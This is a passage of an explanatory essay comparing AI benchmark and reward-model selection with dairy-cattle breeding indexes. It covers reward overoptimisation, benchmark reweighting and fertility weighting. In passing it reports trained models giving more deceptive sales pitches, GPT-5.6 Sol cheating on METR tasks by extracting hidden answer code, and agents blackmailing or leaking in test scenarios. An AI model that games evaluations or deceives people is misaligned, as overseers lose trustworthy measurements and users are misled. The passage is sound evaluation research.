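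Most of these increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misleading sales pitches, for example, rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 13. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in their detailed results the two figures come from different versions of the training. The version with the larger sales gain had a 5.7% rise in deception. The "increase in sales" is a percentage-point gain in win rate among simulated customers.

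Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Before training, they contained over four times as many false claims as Qwen's, but afterwards the numbers were similar. That would make sense if training pulled both models towards a style this audience liked.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. The models again won more often. On average, misrepresentation of products rose by 18% and election disinformation did not change. Encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

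For Llama's sales pitches, omission is the more likely explanation. Real people preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost the same as the simulated win rate. So the training had made the pitches more persuasive, and had not just exploited quirks of the simulated audience. The people could not penalise a false detail unless they knew the product, and El and Zou acknowledge that customers with outside knowledge might do so.

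Qwen's results for sales pitches are harder to interpret. In the first version of the training, its win rate hardly changed, yet misleading pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. If the audience did not prefer the new pitches, its preferences may not have caused the rise. Fine-tuning a model on its own output might make it less careful, whichever messages the audience picks. A comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate these explanations. El and Zou averaged three runs of the fact-checking, which shows how consistent the checker was but not how much the result would vary if they retrained the model.

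### Training on problems that always have an answer

An experiment with mathematics problems is a cleaner case of omission, because software can check the final answer against a known solution. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four language models on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned nothing. Every training problem had an answer, so a model never gained by declining to give one.

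The researchers then tested the models on unsolvable problems, such as ones missing a necessary number. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. All four models gave it less often after training.

The score correctly measured which training problems the models had solved, so this was not an exploit. But it left out the ability to recognise an unsolvable problem, and training damaged that ability even though the training set contained no unsolvable problems. The cause is probably a form of the incentive to guess that many benchmarks create.

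Shi and colleagues added the trait to the score by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and giving 1 point for saying "I don't know" to those. The table compares the two kinds of training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Declines unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Declines unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
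| Solves school word problems | 90% | 85% |
| Solves a standard set of 500 harder problems | 72% | 72% |
| Solves 2023 competition problems | 57% | 50% |

The change restored far more refusals than ordinary training had removed, but it lowered accuracy somewhat. Its effect varied by model. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, still declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems and did not improve much until 30% of the problems in its training set were unanswerable.

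The 99% for factual questions comes from a test that contains only unanswerable questions, so a model that said "I don't know" to everything would score 100%. The mathematics results show that the model still attempts problems it can solve, but Shi and colleagues did not run a matching test with answerable factual questions. The new training data also had errors. When the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems, only 87% were properly unanswerable, so training sometimes penalized a model for a correct solution.

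Side effects can also come from the training method. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made image-generating models produce more visual hallucinations. The researchers attribute this to the usual method, which explores too narrow a range of images, so the feedback concentrates on local details, and has the model imitate its own sampling steps in a way that makes them less consistent. Their modified method reduced high-level hallucinations by 38% and low-level flaws by 49%. If they are right about the cause, a better score alone would not have been enough. They also call for stronger reward models, so they do not consider the score adequate either.

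### How far can a developer push a learned score?

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often train a second AI model, called a reward model, to predict them and use its predictions as the score. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when developers optimize too heavily for such a score.

The experiment used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to compare pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

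They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from their starting distribution. With α and β fitted to the data, the gold score followed:

picking the best of n answers: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The first curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. But d grows very slowly with n, the number of answers to pick from, so if the gain peaked at n = 1,000, it would not disappear until n reached about 50 billion. Under the second formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. In reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

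Training is much easier to overdo than selection, but it can work better if stopped in time. At its peak, reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score than picking the best answer did. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised that peak.

The evidence for the first formula is unusually good: it was fitted to results up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted a new test with n up to 60,000. The cause of the decline is less clear. The smaller reward models were trained on the gold model's overall verdicts, so no trait was deliberately left out. But a small reward model might fail to learn some trait at all, which would have the same effect. A single gold score is not enough to distinguish this from exploitation of random errors.

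Later work has largely confirmed the pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each repetition helps less.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They use d², written K, and let M be the number of comparisons behind the reward model. The best achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

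√(the smaller of K and log M)

Optimising beyond log M cannot raise this ceiling and risks harm. Because the limit is logarithmic, going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the useful K but raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. The rule closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of three sizes. However, the theory assumes that the comparisons reflect everything that matters, apart from noise, so it does not cover omitted traits.

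### Does a more accurate score train a better model?

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with known preferences on a fixed set of answer pairs. This is a kind of retrospective test, and it is a poor guide to how well the reward model will work in training.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares models that reason in writing before judging a short story with models that judge it immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, story-writing models trained with the immediate judges wrote better stories than those trained with the reasoning judges, as rated by a larger judge that was itself trained on Reddit votes.

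In one comparison, training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. A writing model trained with the more accurate judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A writing model trained with the original judge was rated 542 at that step, though it had been behind for part of the run.

The study shows that a judge's accuracy on old stories can fail to predict how it performs on the new stories that training on its verdicts produces. It does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. The ratings depend on the larger judge, which agreed with the Reddit votes on only 79% of held-out pairs, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

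Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer one reason why accuracy can mislead: some errors in a score are harmless, and some even help. In the simplest version of their model, training strengthens an answer at a rate of:

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the best answer should earn a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The model currently gives them 1%, 20% and 79% of the time, so the average reward is −0.62. Training strengthens each answer in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one, which is over 17 times as much. Training therefore moves towards the mediocre answer first and may stay there for a long time. If the mediocre answer is wrongly scored −1, the average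 becomes −0.98, the mediocre answer weakens slightly, and only the best one gains. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

Other errors barely matter. If a bad answer deserves −1 and gets −0.9, training will still usually suppress it as long as the average reward is higher than −0.9. An error also does little harm if the model almost never gives the answer. But the proof covers only a limited training time, and the answer has to be rarer if training runs longer. The gushing answers in the business-plan example were similarly harmless at round 5 but dominant by round 20.

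In one experiment, a model was trained to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both provided less information about its performance, but sometimes trained it better. In other cases, partial credit succeeded where the stricter score failed.

This is a valid objection to treating every gap between a score and the target as damage, but it does not show that traits can be safely omitted. Shang and colleagues study errors in the total reward, and the errors they find helpful are ones that underrate mediocre answers. A score that ignores honesty tends to overrate persuasive falsehoods, an error they class as harmful. Their proofs also use a simplified model with a single prompt.

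They then trained each of four language models with 13 reward models, and compared the gains with an accuracy measure that ignores errors that are harmless under their theory. This measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. A developer choosing between two scores would probably learn more from a trial training run on each. The trial has to be long enough to show a late decline like the one in Raychev and colleagues' run, which someone who stopped at the peak would have missed.

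## Can an AI benchmark suite be tested retrospectively?

So far, an AI benchmark suite can be tested retrospectively only in part. Past AI models can stand in for the bulls, alternative composite scores for the indexes, and later measurements of other traits for the daughters' records. Many benchmark results are public, so anyone can re-rank old models under new weights, and several researchers have done so. Far fewer have measured what a composite leaves out. No published study appears to follow the full cattle design, in which researchers apply several indexes to the same candidates and then compare the selected groups on traits outside those indexes.

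### What a full test would need

Suppose a company chooses models by a composite of coding and science tests, and wants to know whether this favours models that invent facts. It could take these steps:

1. List every model it could have bought during some past period, including unpopular and withdrawn ones. It needs each model's release date, developer and, if possible, size.
2. Write down the composites to compare before looking at any results on invented facts. It needs every model's score on every component, from tests run in the same way.
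3. Choose a test of the omitted trait that no composite includes, and decide in advance how to score it. It needs questions that the models are unlikely to have seen in training.
4. Rank the models under each composite, keeping models of similar size and age together, and form high and low groups. It needs enough models of each kind to fill the groups.
5. Run the omitted-trait test on all of them. It needs access to the models themselves, because published scores rarely cover the trait.
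6. Compare the high groups under the different composites, then repeat the comparison with each developer's models removed in turn. It needs models from many developers.
7. Repeat the whole comparison on models released later. It needs the same data for the new models.

Complete sets of scores are rare. The developer-reported results that Lin and Lin used include a score for only 10.3% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Developers have little reason to publish results that make their models look bad, so the gaps are probably not random. Results from independent testers are more complete, but they also have gaps. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, in which only 96 of the 548 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study.

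Existing benchmarks could supply some of the questions for the omitted-trait test. BenchHub, the collection behind *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, contains 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, sorted by subject, skill and other features. Among the English questions, 65.1% fell outside their benchmark's advertised subjects. A tester could therefore find many questions about art or sport in benchmarks with other purposes, though models may already have been trained on them.

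AI testers can also repeat measurements more easily than breeders can. A cow has only one first lactation, but a tester can run the same model on hundreds of new questions. Testers can use these extra runs to reduce the noise in each measurement, and they can limit the winner's curse by using separate runs for the ranking and the outcome.

### Changing the weights

The largest reweighting study covers the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face ranked freely downloadable models by their average score on six tests. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) took the scores of 4,576 models, drew 10,000 random sets of weights, and checked how often the model in first place changed.

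| How the weights varied | Share of draws with a new leader |
|---|---|
| Close to equal | 12% |
| Moderately | 19% |
| Every possible split equally likely | 38% |
| Most of the weight on one or two tests | 63% |

When every split of the weights was equally likely, 23 different models reached first place. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the mathematics test, so it would have been a poor choice for a buyer who mainly needed mathematics.

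Dropping a test had a similar effect. Two of the six tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro still moved the leader down to fourth and shifted 1,477 models by more than 100 places, although nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

The ranking may be less fragile for a buyer than these figures suggest. Many of the models are variants of one another, so a tiny change in score can move one past dozens of others. Sha and Zhao count how many places models move, which doesn't show how much worse the new leader is than the old one. The 23 models that reached first place are only 0.5% of the list, so changing the weights mostly changes which of a few strong candidates comes first.

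A model's score also depends on the mix of questions. BenchHub repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, two of which copied the mix of subjects in well-known benchmarks. Depending on the mix, a model's accuracy varied by 3.4 percentage points on average in English and 5.0 in Korean.

They also built question sets for particular jobs. For a legal chatbot, Qwen3-30B-A3B ranked first on the specialised set, while the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B ranked first on a general set. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the same model came first on both sets, but the rest of the top five changed. The study shows that specialised sets can change the rankings, but nobody checked whether lawyers or museum visitors were better served by the models those sets ranked highest.

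Both studies use only traits that were already included. The leader ranked poorly in mathematics, for example, but the mathematics test made up one-sixth of its score. A retrospective test of side effects would compare the leaders under different weights on something that none of the six tests measures, such as whether they admit ignorance.

### How many different things does a suite measure?

Sha and Zhao also calculate a suite's effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent signals its scores contain. A standard technique, principal component analysis, breaks the differences between models into separate patterns. A common pattern is that some models do better on everything. If λ is the amount of variation that each pattern accounts for, then:

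effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The effective dimensionality is 36 ÷ 6 = 6 if the six patterns each account for the same amount of variation, and 1 if one pattern accounts for all of it. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the largest pattern accounts for 75.6% of the variation, and the effective dimensionality is 1.66. It would be 1.71 if the other five patterns shared the rest equally.

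The number of categories in a test is a poor guide to its effective dimensionality. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but models that do well in one do well in nearly all the others. The average correlation between subjects is 0.95, and their effective dimensionality is only 1.1.

The result depends on which models a researcher includes. For the six-test suite, it ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven groups of models. When Sha and Zhao sorted the models by overall score and calculated the result for 500 at a time, it fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 near the top. The figure of 1.7 therefore understates how much the six tests disagree about the best models, which are the ones most buyers compare.

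A low effective dimensionality can also hide a trade-off. For two tests with equal spread and a correlation of r, the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1 + r²). This gives 1.04 for a correlation of +0.96, where the tests are nearly interchangeable, and also for −0.96, where a gain on one usually comes with a loss on the other. Checking for side effects therefore requires the correlations and their signs. Like other checks on existing scores, effective dimensionality also cannot show that a trait is missing from the suite.

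### The model-size trap

Larger models tend to be better at everything, which can hide a trade-off among models of the same size. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Size | Composite | Omitted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 20 | 40 |
| B | Small | 30 | 30 |
| C | Small | 40 | 20 |
| D | Large | 60 | 80 |
| E | Large | 70 | 70 |
| F | Large | 80 | 60 |

Across all six models, the composite and the omitted trait correlate at +0.71. The three models with the highest composites average 70 on the omitted trait, and the other three average 30. Someone who compared these groups in a retrospective test would conclude that selecting on the composite protects the trait. But between two models of the same size, the one with the higher composite always scores lower on the trait. A buyer who can afford a large model and picks F for its composite gets the large model that scores worst on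 the trait.

Sha and Zhao found a reversal like this in the correlation between MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning. It was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 within a subset of 188. They attribute the difference largely to model size.

Their own adjustments only partly support this. If size were hiding a trade-off, adjusting for it across the full list should make the correlation negative, but it was still +0.32 among the 3,502 models whose size they could determine. In the subset, the same adjustment only moved the correlation from −0.635 to −0.625. Size therefore explains some of the positive correlation in the full list, but not the change of sign.

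How models entered the subset may explain more. The subset contains models with public scores for every part of each test, and well-known models are over-represented. If a model can become well known by being good at either mathematics or reasoning, models that are bad at both will be scarce in the subset, much as unpopular bulls with poor milk and poor health hardly appear in the cattle data. That scarcity alone could produce a negative correlation. Sha and Zhao mention selection as a possible cause but do not test it.

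Whatever its cause, a negative correlation limits what any composite can do. Sha and Zhao prove that if two tests have a correlation of r, no positive weights can give a composite whose correlation with both tests exceeds:

√((1 + r) ÷ 2)

The limit is 0.87 when r is +0.5 but 0.42 when r is −0.64. One composite can therefore describe both abilities well across the full list but poorly within the subset.

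Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish their size, so Zhu uses release date instead. Date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main pattern behind the scores. Adjusting for date reduced that pattern's share of the variation the tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was wide enough that there may have been no reduction. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an earlier study of the Open LLM Leaderboard, adjusted for size, and Zhu reports that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

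Adjusting for model size and age isn't always right, because larger and newer models often really are better. A company deciding whether to replace a small old model with a large new one should look at the unadjusted correlation, but one choosing among this year's large models should compare only those.

### Measuring traits outside the composite

Some studies examine a trait that a composite leaves out, though none compares several composites in this way. Zhu removed one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools, the average of the others explained 77% of the variation between models. A summary that kept three separate patterns explained 81%, but the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

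So a model's general score is a fairly good guide to its result on a benchmark that the score leaves out. But the typical error was still almost half a standard deviation, which could easily reverse the order of two models with similar averages. The other eleven benchmarks also included three of the professional ones. A composite with no professional benchmarks might predict them less well, but Zhu did not test this.

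The *Safetywashing* study by Ren and colleagues comes closer to the cattle design, because it deliberately kept the traits of interest out of its capability score, which combined twelve benchmarks. Among chat models, two tests of how much people like a model's answers correlated with that score at 0.79 and 0.62. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average.

Ren and colleagues used only one composite, so their results cannot show whether different weights would have selected safer models. Testing other weights would be easy, since they already had the component scores and the safety results for the same models.

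Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured general knowledge separately. More knowledgeable models did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but behaved worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail somebody or leak information (−0.44). Choosing models from this group by knowledge would therefore have tended to select for more of that bad behaviour. Because the evidence comes from only 21 models and invented scenarios, it justifies further investigation but doesn't provide a reliable estimate.

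Another result from the same study shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour by an agent seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks themselves. The correlation between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks was −0.64. Across all 18 models, it was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

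### When the scoring rule decides the result

A tester can also change the outcome by scoring the same runs differently. METR measures AI models by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts:

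| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as failures could underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Other evidence led METR to believe that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

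METR could calculate all three results from one set of runs because it had looked for cheating as well as recording whether each task ended in success. A leaderboard that stores only final scores cannot be rescored retrospectively in this way. If it counted cheating as success, it would favour models that cheat, and its records would not show this.

Tests of an omitted trait have the same problem. In R-Judge, one of Wang and colleagues' four benchmarks, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The main score rises when the model catches unsafe records and falls when it raises false alarms, but gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. A program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

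The trait's correlation with capability also depends on the scoring rule. The main R-Judge score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16. A researcher would conclude from the first measure that a knowledge-based composite already covers this trait, but from the second that the trait needs its own test.

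### Where the comparison with cattle breaks down

The cattle study ranked 106,471 bulls. AI researchers can find thousands of models, but only a few organisations train large ones from scratch, and many of the rest are modified copies. Models from one developer tend to share data, methods and safety training, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten unrelated models. Among Wang and colleagues' 18 models, the correlation was +0.02, but removing one developer's models could shift it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

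This limits what a test can detect. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 20 models are enough to reliably detect a correlation of 0.62. Detecting a correlation of 0.3, which could still matter to a buyer, would take about 85 unrelated models, and there may not be that many at the level of ability the buyer needs.

Models from different developers are also often related, because they learn from much of the same public text and some learn from the output of other models. Cattle breeders can use pedigrees to allow for shared ancestors, but AI developers seldom publish enough about their training data for anyone to make a similar adjustment. Shared data may also include the benchmark questions, which would raise scores on the composite without improving the ability the composite is supposed to measure.

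Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can test it for a trait they have only just thought of, whereas a cow's records remain after she dies. Even when a model is still available, the company may have changed it without changing its name. Wang and colleagues saved their logs so that others could repeat the analysis, but they warn that new runs might not use exactly the same model versions.

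Freely downloadable models avoid this problem, because anyone can keep a copy. Some developers also publish snapshots saved during training. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used 61 to 94 snapshots from each of six models to study how well benchmarks measure progress. These snapshots would add hundreds of candidates to a retrospective test. But successive snapshots of one model differ mainly in how much training they have had, so most of their traits will improve together and hide any trade-offs, just as differences in size do.

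The biggest difference is that developers react to the test by training their next models to do well on it. Once they do this with a new composite, the correlations found in past models may no longer hold. A retrospective test is therefore most useful to a buyer choosing among existing models. Before a developer trains on a composite, or a popular leaderboard adopts it, somebody would also need to train models to do well on each of the competing composites and measure the omitted traits in those models.

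## How can an index protect traits that it would otherwise harm?

The simplest way to protect a trait is to give it a weight in the index. This requires records of the trait and a value for it. Some traits have neither, so breeders, technology companies and AI developers also use other remedies.

| Remedy | What it requires | What it costs | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the trait with a weight | Records and a value per unit | Some gain in the other traits | Traits without a price, and traits whose weight is too small |
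| Hold the trait fixed | Records, or known correlations | Much of the other gains, if records are poor | Improvements that would have been worthwhile |
| Set a minimum level | A test that is accurate near the limit | Good candidates that narrowly fail | Slow decline towards the limit |
| Limit the trait during training | A second score that software can compute | Some progress on the main score | Faults in the second score |
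| Penalise side effects in general | A forecast of what would happen anyway | Useful changes as well as harmful ones | Worlds too complex to forecast |
| Watch the trait without rewarding it | Independent measurements | Harm that occurs before anyone reacts | Traits that nobody thought to watch |

### Adding the trait with a weight

The US net merit index has included fertility since 2003, and its latest version took effect in April 2025. USDA (2025) defines a trait's economic value as the added profit from raising the trait by one unit while every other trait in the index stays the same. For pregnancy rate, the calculation goes like this:

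1. Each extra day a cow takes to conceive costs the farmer about $0.75. One point of pregnancy rate saves four days, or $3 per lactation.
2. USDA moves $0.80 of this to another trait, cow conception rate, because differences in pregnancy rate partly reflect how long farmers choose to wait before inseminating. That leaves $2.20.
3. Cows average 2.7 lactations, but about 30% of them are not inseminated in their last one. Multiplying $2.20 by the remaining 2.4 lactations gives $5.28.
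4. Extra calves add $1.20. The total is $6.48, which the index uses as $6.

Fertile cows also stay in the herd longer, but the index already counts that benefit under productive life, at $30 a month. The $6 for fertility covers only the remaining benefits, so it understates a farmer's total gain from fertility.

To compare traits measured in different units, USDA multiplies each trait's economic value by how widely animals vary genetically in that trait, then expresses the result as a share of the total. Pregnancy rate had an 11% share in 2010 and has 3% now. Some of that drop came from adding new traits. Feed efficiency alone now has 14%, and two conception rates added in 2014 have 3% between them. But pregnancy rate's share also fell relative to those of the older traits. It was more than half of milk fat's share in 2010 and is about an eighth of it now.

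USDA also forecasts how much each trait will change if breeders select on the index:

| Trait | Share of the index | Expected change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Milk volume | 3% | +697 kg |
| Productive life | 12% | +7.7 months |
| Pregnancy rate | 3% | −0.2 points |
| Cow conception rate | 2% | +2.2 points |
| Heifer conception rate | 1% | +2.3 points |

A trait can therefore have a positive weight and still fail to improve. Conception rate in heifers (young females that have not yet calved) has the smallest share in the table but the largest expected gain of the three fertility measures. Correlations with the rest of the index matter more than these small weights do.

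The forecast loss in pregnancy rate is only 0.2 points after ten years of selection, which means cows would take less than a day longer to conceive. The calculation also predates the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's August 2026 correction of its fertility evaluations. The same caution applies to the Council's *2025 Genetic Base Change* (2025), which shows pregnancy rate falling in all six breeds between cows born in 2015 and those born in 2020. Productive life rose in all six over the same period.

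Giving a trait a larger weight helps protect it. USDA publishes a separate index for grazing herds, which need cows to calve in the same season, and in that index a point of pregnancy rate is worth $17.30. Pregnancy rate correlates at +0.04 with the grazing index, compared with −0.02 with net merit. The improvement is small because productive life, which also supports fertility, has a lower value in the grazing index than in net merit.

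USDA acknowledges that society may care about animal welfare, but net merit gives it no monetary value. The index counts a case of mastitis, a painful udder infection, as a loss of $98, which covers treatment, labour and lost milk. Adding another $98 for the cow's suffering would only raise mastitis resistance from about 0.5% of the index to 1%. A breeder who thinks welfare matters a great deal would have to put a much higher price on suffering or protect the trait in some other way.

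### Holding a trait fixed

A poultry breeder might want hens to lay more eggs without changing egg size. In 1959, Kempthorne and Nordskog worked out a restricted index for such cases, which gives the largest gain in overall merit that leaves the chosen trait unchanged on average.

The derivation starts from Hazel's formula, b = P⁻¹Ga, where a lists the value of each trait. These weights maximise:

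a′Gb − ½ b′Pb

The first term is the value of the genetic changes that the index produces, and the second stops the weights from growing without limit. The responses of the individual traits are proportional to the entries of Gb, so holding fertility fixed means that its entry must be zero. The standard method for such problems adds that entry to the expression, multiplied by an unknown number λ. But the first term already contains the same entry, multiplied by the value of fertility. The two combine, and the solution is:

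b = P⁻¹Ga*

Here a* is the same as a, except that the value of fertility has changed by λ. The restricted index is therefore an ordinary index that gives the protected trait a different value, the one that brings its response to zero.

In the earlier yield and fertility example, where the genetic correlation is −0.4 and the breeder knows every breeding value, the restriction implicitly gives fertility a weight of 0.4 relative to yield. The table shows how much gain the breeder loses under the restriction when the target is yield + v × fertility, for different values of v.

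| True value of fertility, v | Gain in target, best index | Gain in target, fertility held fixed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 50% |

The restriction loses most when fertility matters most, because it also prevents fertility from improving. Requiring only that fertility not fall avoids this loss. In the last two rows, the best index already raises fertility, so this weaker requirement would lose nothing.

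Restricting an index can also greatly reduce the gain in overall merit when the traits are positively correlated. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection for the simultaneous improvement of two traits* calculates that unrestricted indexes gained 13.5% more overall merit than a restricted one when the traits were negatively correlated, and 112.2% more when they were positively correlated, because the restricted index then rejects plants that are good at both.

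Protecting a trait sacrifices more of the gain in other traits when records are poor. Under the Israeli estimates for protein and conception, with one record of each per cow, holding conception fixed reduces the gain in protein by 42%, compared with 7.5% if the breeder knew every breeding value. The implied economic value of conception, per genetic standard deviation, rises from 0.38 to about 1.7 times that of protein. It rises because a conception record is a poor guide to a cow's genes, so the index needs a very large weight on it to offset the harm from selecting for protein, and not because the breeder cares more about fertility. Breeders who have records from many daughters of each bull would lose much less of the gain in protein.

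### Choosing the gains first

In 1969 Pesek and Baker proposed an index that does not ask for prices at all. The breeder lists the desired gains, d, and if the index measures all the traits, the weights are:

b = G⁻¹d

In the same example, a breeder who wants fertility to rise by one unit for every two units of yield would use the index yield + 0.75 × fertility. For each unit of selection intensity, yield then rises by 0.71 and fertility by 0.36.

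This is useful for a breeder who knows where the herd should be in ten years but cannot say what a point of fertility is worth. The choice still implies a price, here 0.75. Gibson and Kennedy (1990), in *The use of constrained selection indexes in breeding for economic merit*, show that every restricted or desired-gains index implies such prices. If the true values are known and each extra unit of a trait is worth as much as the last, an ordinary index is by definition the best, and a constrained one will usually do worse, sometimes much worse. They conclude that breeders selecting for profit should avoid constraints. Where the values are uncertain, they recommend estimating them and checking how much the results change under other plausible values.

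Their argument is strong for traits such as conception, where a farmer can add up the costs of semen, labour and delay. It is weaker for welfare, because a more careful estimate of farm profit won't show what a cow's pain is worth. Someone who sets a limit for ethical reasons may know exactly how much profit it costs and still want it. Calculating the implied price is still worthwhile, since it can reveal that the limit protects one trait at a hundred times the price of another that seems just as important.

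The East African bean-breeding study *Multivariate genomic analysis and optimal contributions selection predicts high genetic gains* did this openly. It started from a market price of $0.85 per kilogram and assumed a 15% bonus for beans that cook 10% faster and a 10% bonus for beans with 10% more iron and zinc. The researchers then used software that shows how the gains in each trait change with the implied prices, and adjusted the prices until the gains matched their priorities, with most emphasis on shorter cooking times.

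Economic weights and desired gains are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers. *Evaluating the effectiveness of selection indices and their genomic prediction*, a study of rice breeding, uses the same numbers as economic weights in one index and as desired gains in another. In the yield and fertility example, using 1 and 0.4 as economic weights would hold fertility steady, while using them as desired gains would raise it by 0.4 units for every unit increase in yield.

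A constraint can also increase the gain in other traits, although it cannot increase overall merit. *Evaluation of selection strategies in dual-purpose and specialized breeding of indigenous chicken* reports that holding five traits fixed in dual-purpose birds reduced the gains in production and antibody response, while holding a single trait fixed under one of the specialised goals increased them. An increase can happen if the unrestricted index put some selection pressure on the trait that the breeder then fixed.

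### Setting minimum levels

The simplest limit is a minimum for each trait. Beavis, Lamkey and colleagues describe this method, called independent culling levels, in *Multiple Trait Selection*. The breeder discards every candidate that falls below any of the minimums, however good its other traits are.

In the first example of three bulls, a minimum of zero for fertility rules out A, so the breeder picks B, the best bull on the full target. Raising the minimum to +1 also rules out B, and the breeder has to use C, which is worse than B overall.

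Hazel and Jay Lush found in 1942 that a correctly weighted index does at least as well as culling levels. The next table gives an example, with average gains in standard deviations. The breeder knows every breeding value and keeps 10% of the animals, and yield and fertility have a correlation of −0.4.

| Rule | Yield | Fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the highest yields | +1.76 | −0.70 |
| Discard the least fertile fifth, then keep the highest yields | +1.44 | 0.00 |
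| Use the index that holds fertility fixed | +1.61 | 0.00 |
| Discard the less fertile half, then keep the highest yields | +1.00 | +0.61 |
| Use the index yield + fertility | +0.96 | +0.96 |

An index and a pass mark for fertility can both hold average fertility steady, but the pass mark gives up about 10% more of the yield gain. It treats an animal that barely passes the same as one that passes easily, and it rejects an outstanding milker that narrowly fails.

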